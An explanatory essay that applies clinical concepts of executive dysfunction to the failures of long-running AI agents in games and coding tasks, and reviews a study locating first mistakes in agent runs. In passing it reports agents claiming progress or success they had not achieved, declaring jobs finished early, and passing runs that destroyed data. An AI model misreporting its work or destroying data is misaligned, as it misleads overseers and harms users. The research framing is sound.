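# Diagnosing the failures of long-running AI agents with clinical concepts of executive dysfunction

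## Long-running agents, long games and executive function

A language-model agent is a language model that acts repeatedly in an environment and receives the result of each action before it chooses the next. The environment can be a code repository, a web browser or a video game, and a run can last for days. Over runs that long, agents have persistently repeated actions that had already failed, dropped goals and reported progress they had not made. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage alters behaviour, have described similar failures in people. They use the term executive dysfunction for trouble with planning, switching between tasks and monitoring one's own behaviour. The main reason to borrow from their work is that they have tests for telling one cause of such failures from another. An agent that walks in circles in a video game for a day may have a bad plan, poor memory or a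 poor view of the screen, and each of these problems needs a different fix.

Many of the best-known cases come from games. In Pokémon Red, a role-playing game from the 1990s, the player trains creatures, wins eight badges and then beats a final series of champions. Finishing the game takes a person a few dozen hours and a long series of steps, many of which depend on earlier ones. Anyone can watch a livestream of an agent attempting it.

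### How an agent plays

The model only reads text and images and writes text. The software around it, called the harness, does everything else, including supplying observations, tools, memory files and prompts. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, a blog post by qingze, gives an unusually complete account of a small harness of about 800 lines of code. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 used this harness to play Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, in July 2026.

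In each turn, the harness takes a screenshot, doubles its size and sends it to the model with the model's own notes and a fixed question about what to do next. The model writes a little reasoning about what is on the screen and what to try. It then calls a tool, which means it writes a request that the harness can carry out. In this case, the request is a sequence of one to five button presses. The harness passes the presses to the game, waits until the picture stops changing and takes the next screenshot. The agent needed 1,785 turns to win the first badge. A run's trajectory is the full record of its thoughts, actions and observations, in order.

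The model retains nothing between calls. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout the run, so any information the agent keeps from earlier turns has to be in the context window, the text and images that the model can read at one time, including its instructions and recent history. Screenshots fill that window quickly, so every 20 turns the harness prompts the model to summarise where it is, what has worked and what comes next, then replaces the history, including the screenshots, with the summary. Engineers call this compaction. It does not affect the notes, which the model can rewrite at any time and the harness includes in the context window on every turn, so a line in the notes can survive dozens of compactions.

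This arrangement can produce odd behaviour by itself. However capable the model is, it loses any fact missing from both the summary and the notes, and it rereads any false statement in the notes every turn. In one of qingze's early runs, a small local model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes, and the agent acted on that line for more than 1,800 further turns, disregarding the screen.

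Models also differ in how they use memory files. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* compares the files two models kept while playing Pokémon. An early model's files contained remarks such as that Weedle is a caterpillar. At the same point in the run, the later Claude Opus 4.6 had three badges, ten files sorted into directories and a list of lessons from its own failures. Opus 4.6 both took better notes and played better, so the comparison cannot show which caused the other. In a closer test, using the card game Slay the Spire, Anthropic found that access to memory files improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times more than Claude Opus 4.8's.

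Larger systems use the same loop. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, put four agents into a newly generated Minecraft world with the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. Each agent wrote a short program, such as one to walk to a certain spot and mine the iron nearby, and then received only text in return, which gave its position, health and inventory, what it had found, or an error message. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds. The four agents made roughly 24,000 calls to the model over the whole run, with compaction whenever the context grew too long. They were instructed to store unfinished work and next steps in memory files so that these would survive compaction.

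### Three complaints

The faults first drew wide attention in early 2025, when an Anthropic employee began to livestream Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at Pokémon Red. Within weeks, *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (Bradshaw, 2025) had recorded all of them. The agent got stuck in loops. On its second attempt, it kept circling and re-entering the same buildings when it needed to talk to one particular character to move forward. It also lost sight of goals, and would start to strengthen its team but abandon the training once the team was moderately injured. Finally, it misjudged its progress. After a defeat sent it back to a point before a cave called Mt. Moon, it concluded that it had already got through the cave and deleted its notes on the route.

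### Executive function and the clinician's order of work

Executive functions are the control processes that keep behaviour directed at a goal. They include switching between rules or routines, inhibiting habitual responses, updating what one holds in mind, planning, and monitoring whether the plan is working. Psychologists have several competing models of how to divide up these processes. Dysexecutive syndrome is a pattern of failures in planning, flexibility and control of behaviour, usually after brain damage, typically to the frontal lobes. Someone with the syndrome may talk fluently, see normally and know every step of a recipe, but still fail to prepare the meal.

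An executive function is a construct, a capacity that clinicians cannot observe directly and must infer from behaviour on several tests. They start with a sign, which is something the patient visibly does wrong. They then list the constructs that could explain the sign and look for a test whose result would depend on which explanation is correct.

The clock-drawing test is a simple example. The examiner asks the patient to draw a clock that shows ten past eleven, then draws one and asks the patient to copy it. A badly drawn first clock is only a sign, since poor sight, an unsteady hand or poor planning could each produce it. If the copy comes out well, sight and hand are evidently good enough, and the examiner suspects the patient's ability to organise a drawing without a model, though a further test is needed to rule out poor memory of what a clock looks like. A dissociation is a result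 like this one, in which one ability fails while another stays intact. A second patient with the reverse pattern strengthens the evidence, because the examiner can then no longer explain the first result by saying that one task was harder. Neuropsychologists call the pair a double dissociation.

### The argument of 2025

Bradshaw used the clinical term because Claude performed so unevenly. The model reasoned well over short stretches, such as a single battle, but on one attempt it spent 78 hours getting out of Mt. Moon. A friend quoted at length in the post called executive function "an unsolved problem", using the term for things like goals, prioritisation and attention. The friend's evidence resembled an experiment, because the developer had given the agent a new memory system after the second attempt, with short-term and long-term files. Navigation improved, but the agent still could not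 pursue two goals at once and still discarded good notes because of a goal it had not reached. Bradshaw concluded that executive function was the big missing piece and that supplying it would probably take a new paradigm.

One commenter objected that people get stuck on trivial obstacles too. At eight or nine, the commenter had failed to leave the first room of Pokémon Red, where the player has to stand on a carpet and press down to exit. The commenter also wanted to separate Claude's weaknesses into memory, vision and executive function, and guessed that its executive function "actually isn't that bad" and might match a human's. The commenter found this hard to judge because Claude's memory, especially its visual memory, seemed worse than a six-year-old's.

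The commenter had the better method, whether or not the guess was right. Deleting the notes would have been reasonable if the agent really had left Mt. Moon. Its error was concluding that it had left, and a misread screen, a lost record of the defeat or a failure to check could each have led to that conclusion. Later attempts did not settle the matter. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both stalled near the end of the game at puzzles with floor switches, and Opus 4.7, which had better vision, got past them. This suggests that better vision helped, but poor vision may not fully explain the earlier failures, because some viewers had watched Opus 4.6 notice a switch and dismiss it as decoration.

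### Where long games stand in late 2026

Bradshaw described the failures of a model from early 2025. Agents have since completed the game that model failed to finish, along with much harder games.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue, which is nearly identical to Pokémon Red, on 2 May 2025, after 813 hours. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), explains that the independent developer Joel Zhang was still changing the harness during that run. A second run, with the finished harness and a newer version of the model, took 406.5 hours, so the halving can't be attributed to the harness alone. Late in 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.1 finished Pokémon Crystal, a longer and more complex game, in 108 hours and 9,454 steps. Gemini's first run had taken more than 106,000 steps. Claude did not complete Pokémon Red until May 2026, when Opus 4.7 did so with a sparser harness than Gemini had used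 for its first win. In June Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten FireRed from raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game state.

In the autumn, agents also finished games in other genres. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed the three-dimensional puzzle game Portal in about 24 hours and 3,336 tool calls, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. The Minecraft team killed the game's dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. In December, *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) reported an agent that finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077, a large modern action game, in 23.7 hours. The agent had trained on more than 10,000 hours of gameplay from 134 games, but it also completed the story of a Cyberpunk expansion that was absent from its training. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) found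 that leading models, which could barely win some months earlier, now win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

The Minecraft agents finished the game despite many faults. They died 605 times. They opened the way to the dragon after about 13 hours, then took nearly eight more to work out that a ring of crystals kept healing it. One agent's program falsely reported a success, much as Claude had done at Mt. Moon, but this time the agent retracted the claim two minutes later. It is unclear how much credit the model deserves for that correction, because the agents were instructed to verify the result of every action and report outcomes honestly.

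Some of the wins also suggest more planning than the agent needed, because it already knew from training how to progress through the game. When qingze read Claude Fable 5's reasoning, the model had written down which city to visit, whom to talk to and what to collect 141 turns before the game gave it the item, although the prompt told it not to rely on what it remembered of Pokémon.

Zou finds that low-level control is no longer Lumine 2's main bottleneck, and that its recurring failures point to memory and in-context learning, the ability to learn from the context window without further training. This finding is closer to the commenter's position in the 2025 argument than to Bradshaw's, but it may not hold for larger systems. Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, notes that Lumine 2 builds on a model with nine billion parameters. It works with a recent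 history of 24 seconds and an episodic history of some minutes. One would expect memory to fail first in an agent with these limits.

Comparisons between these runs are weak in any case, because the harnesses have so little in common.

| Run | What reaches the model | What the model sends back | Does the game wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon FireRed (qingze) | One screenshot and the model's own notes | One to five button presses | No |
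| Portal (Tom's Hardware) | Screenshots and the character's position | A sequence of inputs | Yes |
| Minecraft (Faldor and colleagues) | Text: position, health, inventory, errors | A short program | No |
| Cyberpunk 2077 (Faisal) | Five screenshots a second | A keyboard or mouse action every 200 milliseconds | No |

Even among Pokémon harnesses, the amount of help given to the model varies widely. Of nine well-known open-source harnesses that qingze examined, only one gave the model nothing but screenshots. Others read coordinates from the game's memory and added them to the prompt, and one never passed the screenshot to the model. Builders add such aids because models have had trouble telling walkable tiles from walls, so each aid covers a weakness that a harness with fewer aids would expose. Sometimes the aid is another model. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing,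 2026) reports that Jev, which is not a language model and only picks from a list of choices, won in under a week. Claude Opus 5 coached Jev through its dead ends, so a second model did at least part of the work of getting unstuck, the part of the game that had led Bradshaw to talk of executive function.

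## The clinical models and what would count as transfer

Bradshaw treated executive function as a single missing ability, but neuropsychologists divide it into parts because a patient who fails at one part often manages the others. They still disagree about how to divide it, so different schools can label the same behaviour differently, in both patients and agents.

### How psychologists divide control

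Much of the later work starts from a model that Donald Norman and Tim Shallice proposed around 1980. Baddeley (2021) recalls in *Developing the Concept of Working Memory* that Norman wanted to explain slips of action, such as setting off for the supermarket on a Saturday and arriving at the office, while Shallice wanted to explain the sometimes bizarre behaviour of people with frontal lobe damage. They concluded that people control action in two ways. Most of the time, well-learned routines, which they called schemas, run with little attention. The schemas compete in a process that Norman and Shallice called contention scheduling. Each schema gains strength from whatever is in view, and the strongest produces the next action. When no routine will work, for instance because an accident has blocked the usual road, a second component, the supervisory attentional system, intervenes and plans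 another route.

The model explains some odd signs, such as utilisation behaviour. Without supervision, whatever objects are within reach should drive a patient's actions, and clinicians have seen this happen. A patient who sees a pack of cards may start dealing, even though the examiner has just set a different task.

Baddeley and Graham Hitch had proposed that working memory, the ability to hold information for a short time and manipulate it, consists of two temporary stores, one for speech and one for images, and an attentional controller called the central executive. They had said little about how the controller worked, and Baddeley later adopted Norman and Shallice's supervisory system as his account of it. Critics objected that the central executive was a homunculus, a little man in the head who does whatever the theory can't explain. Baddeley replied that a homunculus is useful if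 the theorist treats it as a reminder of an unsolved problem and later returns to solve it. He listed four jobs that any executive would need to do, which were focusing attention, dividing it, switching it and drawing on long-term memory. He then studied them one at a time, hoping eventually to make the homunculus unnecessary.

Of these jobs, dividing attention has better support than switching. Baddeley and his colleagues gave people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy people a tracking task and a digit-recall task, first adjusting the difficulty so that both groups did equally well on each task alone. Doing both tasks at once barely affected the healthy people but substantially affected the patients. Experiments on switching pointed to a surprisingly large contribution from the speech store, and Baddeley now thinks people probably have several ways of switching rather than a single capacity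 for it.

In 2000, Akira Miyake and colleagues published results from 137 healthy students who had each done nine short tasks: three that required switching, three that required updating information held in mind, and three that required inhibiting a habitual response. They statistically isolated what the three tasks in each group had in common and treated that as the ability, setting aside what was specific to each task, such as how fast a student names colours. The three abilities correlated with one another, but not closely enough to be one ability.

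Donald Stuss and Michael Alexander studied patients with damage in a known part of the frontal lobes, and gave them tasks about as simple as pressing a key when a letter appears. They separated three processes. Energization starts a response and keeps it going, task setting links each signal to the right response, and monitoring checks performance over time and adjusts it. Since damage in different places impaired different processes, they doubted that a single dysexecutive syndrome exists. In *Dysexecutive Syndrome*, Godefroy, Azouvi and colleagues kept the name but used it in the plural, with separate criteria for behavioural and cognitive syndromes and a battery of seven cognitive tests.

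Even this finer division can be hard to apply. Stuss and Alexander expected patients with poor monitoring to make errors of every kind, and patients with poor task setting to err mainly by responding when they shouldn't. *Anterior attentional system efficacy in Parkinson's disease* reports that people with both Parkinson's disease and dementia fitted both descriptions, so their pattern of errors could not be traced to a single process.

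An agent with six jobs to do might stay on the first until its budget runs out. On Norman and Shallice's account, supervision failed to interrupt a routine. In Miyake's terms, the agent is poor at switching. In Stuss and Alexander's, it may be poor at monitoring, because it never checked how much of the budget it had spent. The behaviour alone doesn't favour any of these three hypotheses.

### Patients who passed the tests and failed the errands

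Clinicians had long seen patients with frontal damage who did well on standard tests but badly in everyday life. *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test* suggests a likely reason, which is that standard tests rarely require patients to plan for more than a few minutes or to manage competing tasks. In a standard test, the examiner hands over the material, explains the task and says when to stop. Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, described two tests that remove most of this help.

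The Six Element Test gives a person about fifteen minutes for six simple tasks. *The Behavioral and Cognitive Executive Disorders of Stroke* describes a version with two tasks each of picture naming, arithmetic and dictation, and a rule about switching between them. The score depends on how many of the six tasks the person attempts without breaking the rule. The test is hard because the person has to leave one task unfinished and start another at a sensible moment, without any cue.

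For the Multiple Errands Test, Shallice and Burgess sent people to a shopping street near the National Hospital in London. The participants had to buy a brown loaf and a packet of pastilles, find out what they would need to know to send a postcard, and carry out several other errands while spending as little money as possible.

Shallice and Burgess gave both tests to three patients with traumatic injuries that involved the prefrontal part of the brain. All three had severe difficulty with both tests and typically spent too long on individual tasks. Yet they scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two of them also did well on various other tests of frontal function. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and poor motivation, and argued that the patients formed an intention, such as moving on to the arithmetic after a few minutes, but could not reactivate it later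 when nothing in front of them prompted it.

Three patients is a small sample, and head injuries seldom damage only one area. In *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Tranel and colleagues repeated the tests with nine patients who had damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes. They compared them with eight patients with other prefrontal damage, seventeen with damage outside the frontal area and twenty healthy people. The patient groups did not differ on standard executive tests. On the Six Element Test, the nine attempted 3.7 tasks on average and the healthy people 4.9, but in groups this small the difference could be due to chance. The difference became clear only at a shopping mall, where everyone had to buy six things, find out four facts and check in once. There the nine made significantly more errors than the healthy people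 and the patients with damage outside the frontal area, but not significantly more than those with other prefrontal damage. The errands therefore revealed a deficit that the standard tests had missed, but the results did not firmly link it to one region.

Two details of this study are worth copying in tests of agents. The scorers sorted errors into inefficiencies, rule breaks, misunderstandings of a task and failures to complete it, which separates someone who misread an instruction from someone who understood it but did not act. Tranel and colleagues also chose healthy people who did not know the town, so that they would start with about the same knowledge as the patients. Few tests of agents have met that condition. A model tested on Pokémon, for example, may have read about the game during training.

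### Why a low score does not name the deficit

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a patient sorts cards by colour, shape or number and has to work out the rule from the examiner's "right" or "wrong" after each card. After a run of correct sorts, the examiner changes the rule without saying so. To do well, the patient has to see the cards properly, remember the last few answers, notice that the old rule has stopped working, drop it, find the new one and stick to it. A low score can come from a failure at any of these steps. Psychologists use the term "task impurity" for the fact that every test draws on several abilities at once.

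According to *Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models*, damage to one part of the prefrontal cortex mainly impairs the shift to a new rule, while damage to another part makes patients lose a rule they already had. Two patients can thus get the same low score for nearly opposite reasons. Miyake's much simpler tasks have the same problem, because switching may itself require updating, monitoring and inhibition. The three abilities may then correlate because the tasks overlap, even if there is no general executive process.

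Baddeley's patient RJ had dense amnesia and some trouble with perception, along with what looks like a textbook executive deficit. He made 45 errors on the card test, 43 of which were perseverations, meaning that he kept using a rule after it had stopped being appropriate. When asked to name animals, he produced only one, yet he readily answered "kangaroo" when asked about an Australian animal that hops, so he had the knowledge but could not search it unaided. Baddeley decided that such a mixture of deficits allowed few firm conclusions. The Pokémon agents of 2025, with their weak vision, lost history and doubtful planning, resemble RJ much more than they resemble the three patients of 1991.

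Researchers can reduce impurity by using several tests that share only the ability in question, as Miyake did, or by changing one demand of a task at a time. Neither method ensures ecological validity, the degree to which a test result predicts behaviour in ordinary life. Baddeley and his colleagues tested 32 patients with frontal damage, half of whom had behavioural problems in daily life. Card sorting and word fluency, though well established and sensitive to brain damage, did not distinguish the patients with these problems from those without them, but a test of doing two tasks at once did.

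For agents, the harness often provides the help that an examiner would give a patient. Even qingze's small harness prompts the model on every turn, whereas the shoppers in London had no such prompting. An agent may do well under such a harness and badly under one that leaves it to decide when to look at its notes, so a result applies to the model and harness together. A text version of the card test has a further weakness, because textbooks often describe the test and a model may recognise it and expect the rule to change.

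### A damaged network makes coffee

Psychologists have already argued about whether an artificial system, in this case a small neural network that simulated making coffee, can have a patient's deficit.

In 2000, Cooper and Shallice implemented contention scheduling as a computer program. They built a hierarchy of schemas by hand, with making coffee at the top, adding sugar below it and picking up a spoon below that, and let the schemas compete. The program could carry out the task, but when they disturbed the competition, it made errors similar to those of patients with action disorganisation syndrome, who muddle everyday tasks such as making a drink or packing a lunchbox.

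In *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (2004), Botvinick and Plaut built a network without a schema hierarchy. It received a description of the object in view and the object in hand, and produced the next action. Between input and output was a layer of units whose activity fed back into the same layer at the next step. This feedback was the network's only record of what it had done so far. The network needed that record because a cup of coffee can look the same before and after sugar is added. Botvinick and Plaut trained the network on example sequences for making coffee and tea until it could reproduce them.

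To simulate damage, they added random noise to the activity of that inner layer at every step. With a little noise, the network made the kind of slips that healthy people make when distracted. It performed most subtasks correctly but went wrong at the junction between two of them, where it might continue with a sequence from a different point in the task or from making the other drink. With more noise, its behaviour became fragmented and it left out more and more steps, as severely affected patients do. The network produced both patterns without a separate supervisor or explicit schemas.

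The model also yielded a counterintuitive prediction. If slips come from a blurred record of the context, interrupting someone in the middle of a subtask should cause more errors at the next junction than interrupting them at the junction itself, because the blur has time to grow. Botvinick and Bylsma found this effect when they repeatedly interrupted people making coffee.

Cooper and Shallice published a detailed critique of Botvinick and Plaut's network in 2006 and defended their own hierarchy. Botvinick and Plaut (2006) replied in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* that the critics had mistaken superficial features of the implementation for the theory. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* objects that the way the network learned is implausible and that the network cannot account for the goal-directedness of human behaviour. The second objection matters more for agents.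 The network continued sequences it had learned and had no separate representation of a goal, so it can't reproduce the case of a patient who still intends to finish the errands but doesn't. The positions had moved closer by 2013, when Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal's *The Goal Circuit Model* combined goals imposed from above with learning and with actions triggered by the surroundings.

Botvinick and Plaut's work is a good precedent for diagnosing agents because they knew what they had damaged, varied the amount of damage, and derived a prediction that others could check in people. But a hand-built hierarchy and a trained network with no hierarchy both made patient-like errors after damage, so we cannot tell from such errors what kind of system made them.

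### Four levels of transfer

Claiming that an agent "has" a clinical deficit can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence. Comparing the agent with six jobs to the 1991 patients can illustrate these meanings.

| Level of transfer | What has to hold | What it would mean for the agent with six jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | The behaviour looks alike | The agent can do each job separately but stays too long on one |
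| Functional | The same manipulations worsen or help it | An occasional signal to stop and think gets both patient and agent to move on |
| Mechanistic | The cause is alike | In both, the intention to move on is still stored, but nothing reactivates it in time |
| Predictive | The label forecasts failures on new tasks | In a code repository, the agent forgets a delayed instruction but follows one that an error message brings up |

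Descriptive transfer is cheap. With enough hours of livestream, someone will find a moment that resembles almost any syndrome.

Showing functional transfer requires an experiment whose manipulation targets one specific failure. Repeating the full instructions every few minutes would help an agent that had the intention but did not act on it, but it would help just as much if compaction had deleted the instructions, which is a failure of memory. A signal that contains no instructions separates the two cases better, because it can only help an agent that still has the instructions somewhere.

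Mechanistic transfer is the hardest to show because it requires evidence about what happens inside both the model and the patient, and the coffee dispute suggests that what happens inside the patient is far from settled. The predictive level does not depend on it. A label could reliably predict an agent's failures even if their causes were quite different from a patient's, and that prediction is what someone needs when deciding whether to trust the agent with a week of unsupervised work. But a prediction only counts if it beats the obvious one that an agent that failed at one long task will fail at another, so it has to cover the tasks the agent will manage as well as those it will fail.

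By these standards, Botvinick and Plaut's network has good descriptive transfer. The interruption experiment adds functional evidence. It also adds some predictive evidence because the forecast came before the result, although the forecast concerned the same coffee task and healthy people. Cooper and Shallice disputed the mechanistic claim.

### The charge of anthropomorphism

An obvious objection is that clinical terms treat software as a person. Words such as "neglect" and "unaware" come from the study of people, so a reader may assume that an agent described with them has an inner life. The words also imply that an injury took away an ability the agent once had. A stroke patient could once cook a meal, but a model that can't find its way out of a cave may never have been able to. The most serious problem is that a label may be mistaken for an explanation, since saying that an agent repeats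 itself because it perseverates only restates the behavior.

Defenders can reply that psychologists define these constructs by function, and the history of the term "dysexecutive syndrome" supports them. Baddeley and Barbara Wilson, who used the term in the title of their paper on RJ, introduced it because they disliked "frontal lobe syndrome", which attached a loose collection of behaviours to a place in the brain. They wanted a term that described the behaviour and left the anatomy open. They had only patients in mind, but if a diagnosis does not depend on where in the brain the fault lies, it is a fairly small step to say that it does not require a brain. Researchers could likewise study the coffee network's slips without attributing human needs to it.

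The reply works for constructs such as switching, which psychologists can specify entirely by inputs and outputs, but not for any construct whose definition includes a feeling. Anyone who justifies a clinical term by its function also needs evidence about function, which a descriptive match does not provide. Baddeley's conditions for using the homunculus apply equally to labels that pass for explanations. The label has to be treated as marking a problem, and someone has to solve that problem later.

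The point about injury is harder to answer. A clinician can compare patients with healthy people of the same age and education, or with their own abilities before the injury. An agent has no earlier healthy state, and people are a doubtful control because an agent reads faster than any of them but sees worse than most. The best available comparison is usually with the same agent under slightly different conditions, or with another model in the same harness.

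### Language models as frontal patients

Tian, Cai and colleagues (2026) make the boldest version of the clinical comparison in *Beyond Scaling*. They write that patients with focal prefrontal damage keep their language and general knowledge but fail at multi-step planning and at carrying out goals, and that today's leading language models "occupy precisely this pathological state". They argue that a decade of scaling has built something like the back of the brain, which stores knowledge, and that engineers must now add a counterpart to the front, a separate software layer that breaks down goals, manages memory and detects errors. They also want this layer to run on the user's device.

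The comparison has some merit as a description. In early 2025, Claude reasoned well in single Pokémon battles but still got lost in Mt. Moon. But Tian and colleagues do not compare any agent's trajectory with a patient's record, and "precisely" is too strong for models that now finish such games. They also do not report an experiment that would show functional transfer, such as one showing that the same support helps both patients and models. Their predictions are about how personal agents will develop and where they will run, not which new tasks an agent should fail.

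They note among the limitations that the analogy is functional, not anatomical, and has to support only the separation of knowledge from executive control. Yet they also conclude that control cannot emerge from more training and that engineers must build it as a distinct part. The clinical evidence does not support that conclusion about mechanism. People who lose a particular part of the brain lose control, but it doesn't follow that every system without such a part lacks control. A network built by Botvinick and Plaut is a small counterexample, since it ordered its actions correctly until they added noise. The recent Pokémon wins also count against the conclusion, since newer Claude models needed less help from the harness, the software around them, though they still relied on it.

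Park (2026), in *Position*, offers a rival diagnosis. Park also starts from models that are fluent but poor at long-term planning, and attributes the problem to a lack of explicit memory, which depends on the hippocampus and stores facts and events. This would make the model more like a patient with amnesia than one with frontal lobe damage. Both comparisons fit this general pattern about equally well, and only experiments that separate memory from control could decide between them.

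### Constructs without an obvious counterpart

Some clinical terms, most clearly fatigue, correspond to little in an agent. *Dynamics of Neuropsychological Symptoms during the Training of Executive Functions* lists slowness, poor focus and fatigue as signs of weak energization. An agent can also get worse as a run goes on, but this is because the text in its context window has changed, not the model. The decline resembles fatigue but fails the functional test, because a tired person needs rest, whereas rest would do nothing for the agent and a fresh context window might restore it at once.

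Apathy is harder to apply to agents. RJ could be passive and apathetic, and clinicians recognise apathy by how little a person starts without prompting. In most harnesses the agent never has to start anything, because the software calls the model again after every action. An agent may stop early and declare a job finished, which an observer could take for a lack of drive, but it could equally have misjudged its progress or learned in training to give short answers. "Stops early" is the safer description, because apathy in a patient includes a loss of interest, and nobody knows how to establish whether a model has interest.

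Lesion site has no direct counterpart in AI agents either. Neuropsychologists learned much of what they know by comparing people with damage in different places, as Tranel and Stuss did. An agent that fails at Pokémon has no damaged area that a scan could find. The fault may lie in its training, its notes or a harness that didn't show it the wall it kept walking into. Researchers can disable part of a model and watch what changes, but like Botvinick and Plaut, they know where the lesion is before they see the behaviour because they made it themselves.

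## Reading the run: finding the first mistake and ruling out faults of sight and interface

An agent leaves a complete record of what it did, which an investigator can examine in place of a brain scan. The investigator can look through this record for the step where the run first went wrong and check what the agent knew then. The most obvious failure is often a poor place to start, because it may only be the result of an earlier, less noticeable one.

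### Marking the first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines an error precisely enough for two people to look for it independently. It divides a run into steps, each consisting of a thought, an action and the observation that follows. A thought or action is an error if it commits the agent to something (just looking at a file does not), is wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and takes the task away from any path that could still solve it. The first mistake is the earliest error in the run.

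The ban on hindsight matters most when an agent is exploring. An agent that searches two empty rooms before finding a key in a third has made no error, since it couldn't have known where the key was. But if it goes back to search a room that its notes list as empty, it has made an error. The condition about solvable paths is less strict than it sounds, because an agent can make an error and still finish the task if a later step makes up for it. Rahman and colleagues call this recovery and judge it by the final result.

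They also separate root faults, which are new errors, from cascades, which follow from earlier ones. Claude deleted its Mt. Moon notes because it wrongly believed it had already left the cave, so the belief was the root fault and the deletion was a cascade. Protecting the notes from deletion would not have corrected the belief.

### What 2,518 runs showed

Rahman and colleagues applied this scheme to 2,518 runs, of which 1,851 involved work in a Linux terminal, 565 software repair and 102 biological data analysis. Most of the agents used models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, so newer agents may fail at different rates. People marked the mistakes, and a language model then sorted 6,967 of them, all from the terminal and software runs, into failure types that the researchers had fixed in advance. The list had 88 types in ten families, and 78 of the types occurred.

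Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all mistakes, but only about a third of them were root faults. Reasoning and planning errors made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes. An engineer who only counted mistakes would work mostly on commands, even though many bad commands came from a false belief several steps earlier.

After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5% of runs, their written reasoning never acknowledged the mistake. When they noticed it, the reason was usually an error message printed by the environment. They caught the mistake unaided in only about one run in seven.

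The data do not support the explanation that agents fail because they don't notice their mistakes. In software repair, agents overlooked the first mistake in 76% of cases and still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test often exposed the fault. In the terminal, they usually noticed the first mistake but solved only 19% of tasks. Within each kind of work, noticing made almost no difference. Agents in the terminal recovered in 18% of runs when they noticed and 16% when they did not, and in software repair they recovered in 76% either way. Pooling the two kinds of work makes noticing appear harmful, because most of it happened in the terminal, where recovery was rare anyway. Rahman and colleagues treat these results as provisional because they rest on smaller samples and on a model's interpretation of the agents' reasoning.

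Errors also clustered. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software repair and 5.3% in the terminal. After a wrong step, those figures rose to 40.4% and 58.1%, making an error roughly 11 to 14 times as likely. Rahman and colleagues take this as evidence that one mistake spreads into the next. Part of the increase probably arises because a weak model on a hard task makes many errors close together even if none of them causes another. They also cite a fall in root faults from 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last, though this depends on the model's classification of which errors were consequences of earlier ones.

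In about 43% of the failed runs, the coders found no single decisive mistake, and the run went wrong gradually through several weak decisions. This is a serious gap for clinical questions, because the patients that Shallice and Burgess described in 1991 failed in much the same way. A patient may do every sum correctly but spend so long on the arithmetic that they never reach the dictation, and there is no particular sum at which they should have stopped. An agent with six jobs to do could likewise fail without a first mistake. For such runs, the coder needs a measure of the whole trajectory, such as how the agent divided its time.

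The final result can't replace this kind of reading, because about 84% of failed terminal and software runs ended on a step that looked correct, and some runs that passed had destroyed data along the way.

### How far coders agree

Two coders can agree by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. If two coders agree on 80% of runs and chance would give 50%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

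Rahman and colleagues' human coders reached an agreement of 0.77 on whether a run contained a first mistake and 0.73 on where it was. This is good agreement for such long records, but the coding screen for the science runs also showed a model's suggestions, which may have led coders towards the same answer.

Naming the mistake was much harder. Two language models classified mistakes that people had already marked. They agreed on the family with a kappa of 0.66 and on root versus cascade with 0.64, but on the exact type with only 0.30. Both models came from Google's Gemini series, so shared biases may have inflated even the higher figures. Rahman and colleagues sensibly base no conclusions on individual types.

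A clinical diagnosis usually needs the exact error type. An agent that keeps trying the same locked door could fit "repeated same action" in the action family, "circular reasoning" in the reasoning family, "failed to adapt" under metacognition, "failed to stop" under termination or "lost progress track" under memory, and these labels suggest different deficits. A single overall kappa doesn't show which types the models confused, and agreement may be higher than 0.30 for a sharply defined type, such as rerunning a failed command unchanged. But a count of "failed to adapt" can't be read as a count of agents with a particular deficit.

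Empty categories need the same caution. The models labelled none of nearly 7,000 mistakes as "no reflection", defined as never stepping back despite repeated failure. But more than a third of the runs with a first mistake contained no sign that the agent had noticed it, so the models were probably giving such behaviour other labels.

A model that could find the first mistake would save people from reading hundreds of steps. Rahman and colleagues made 1,423 of the runs into a benchmark called TRAVERSE and tested six leading models on it. The best result on failed software runs was 26.8%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best on failed terminal runs was 32.3%, from GPT-5.5. On the much shorter science runs, GPT-5.5 reached 63.2%. The models often came close. When answers within three steps of the mistake counted as correct, GPT-5.5 rose from 21.9% to 48.7% on software. When asked only whether a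 software run had gone wrong, the models erred in different directions. About two in five of the runs that GPT-5.5 flagged were correct, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of the bad ones.

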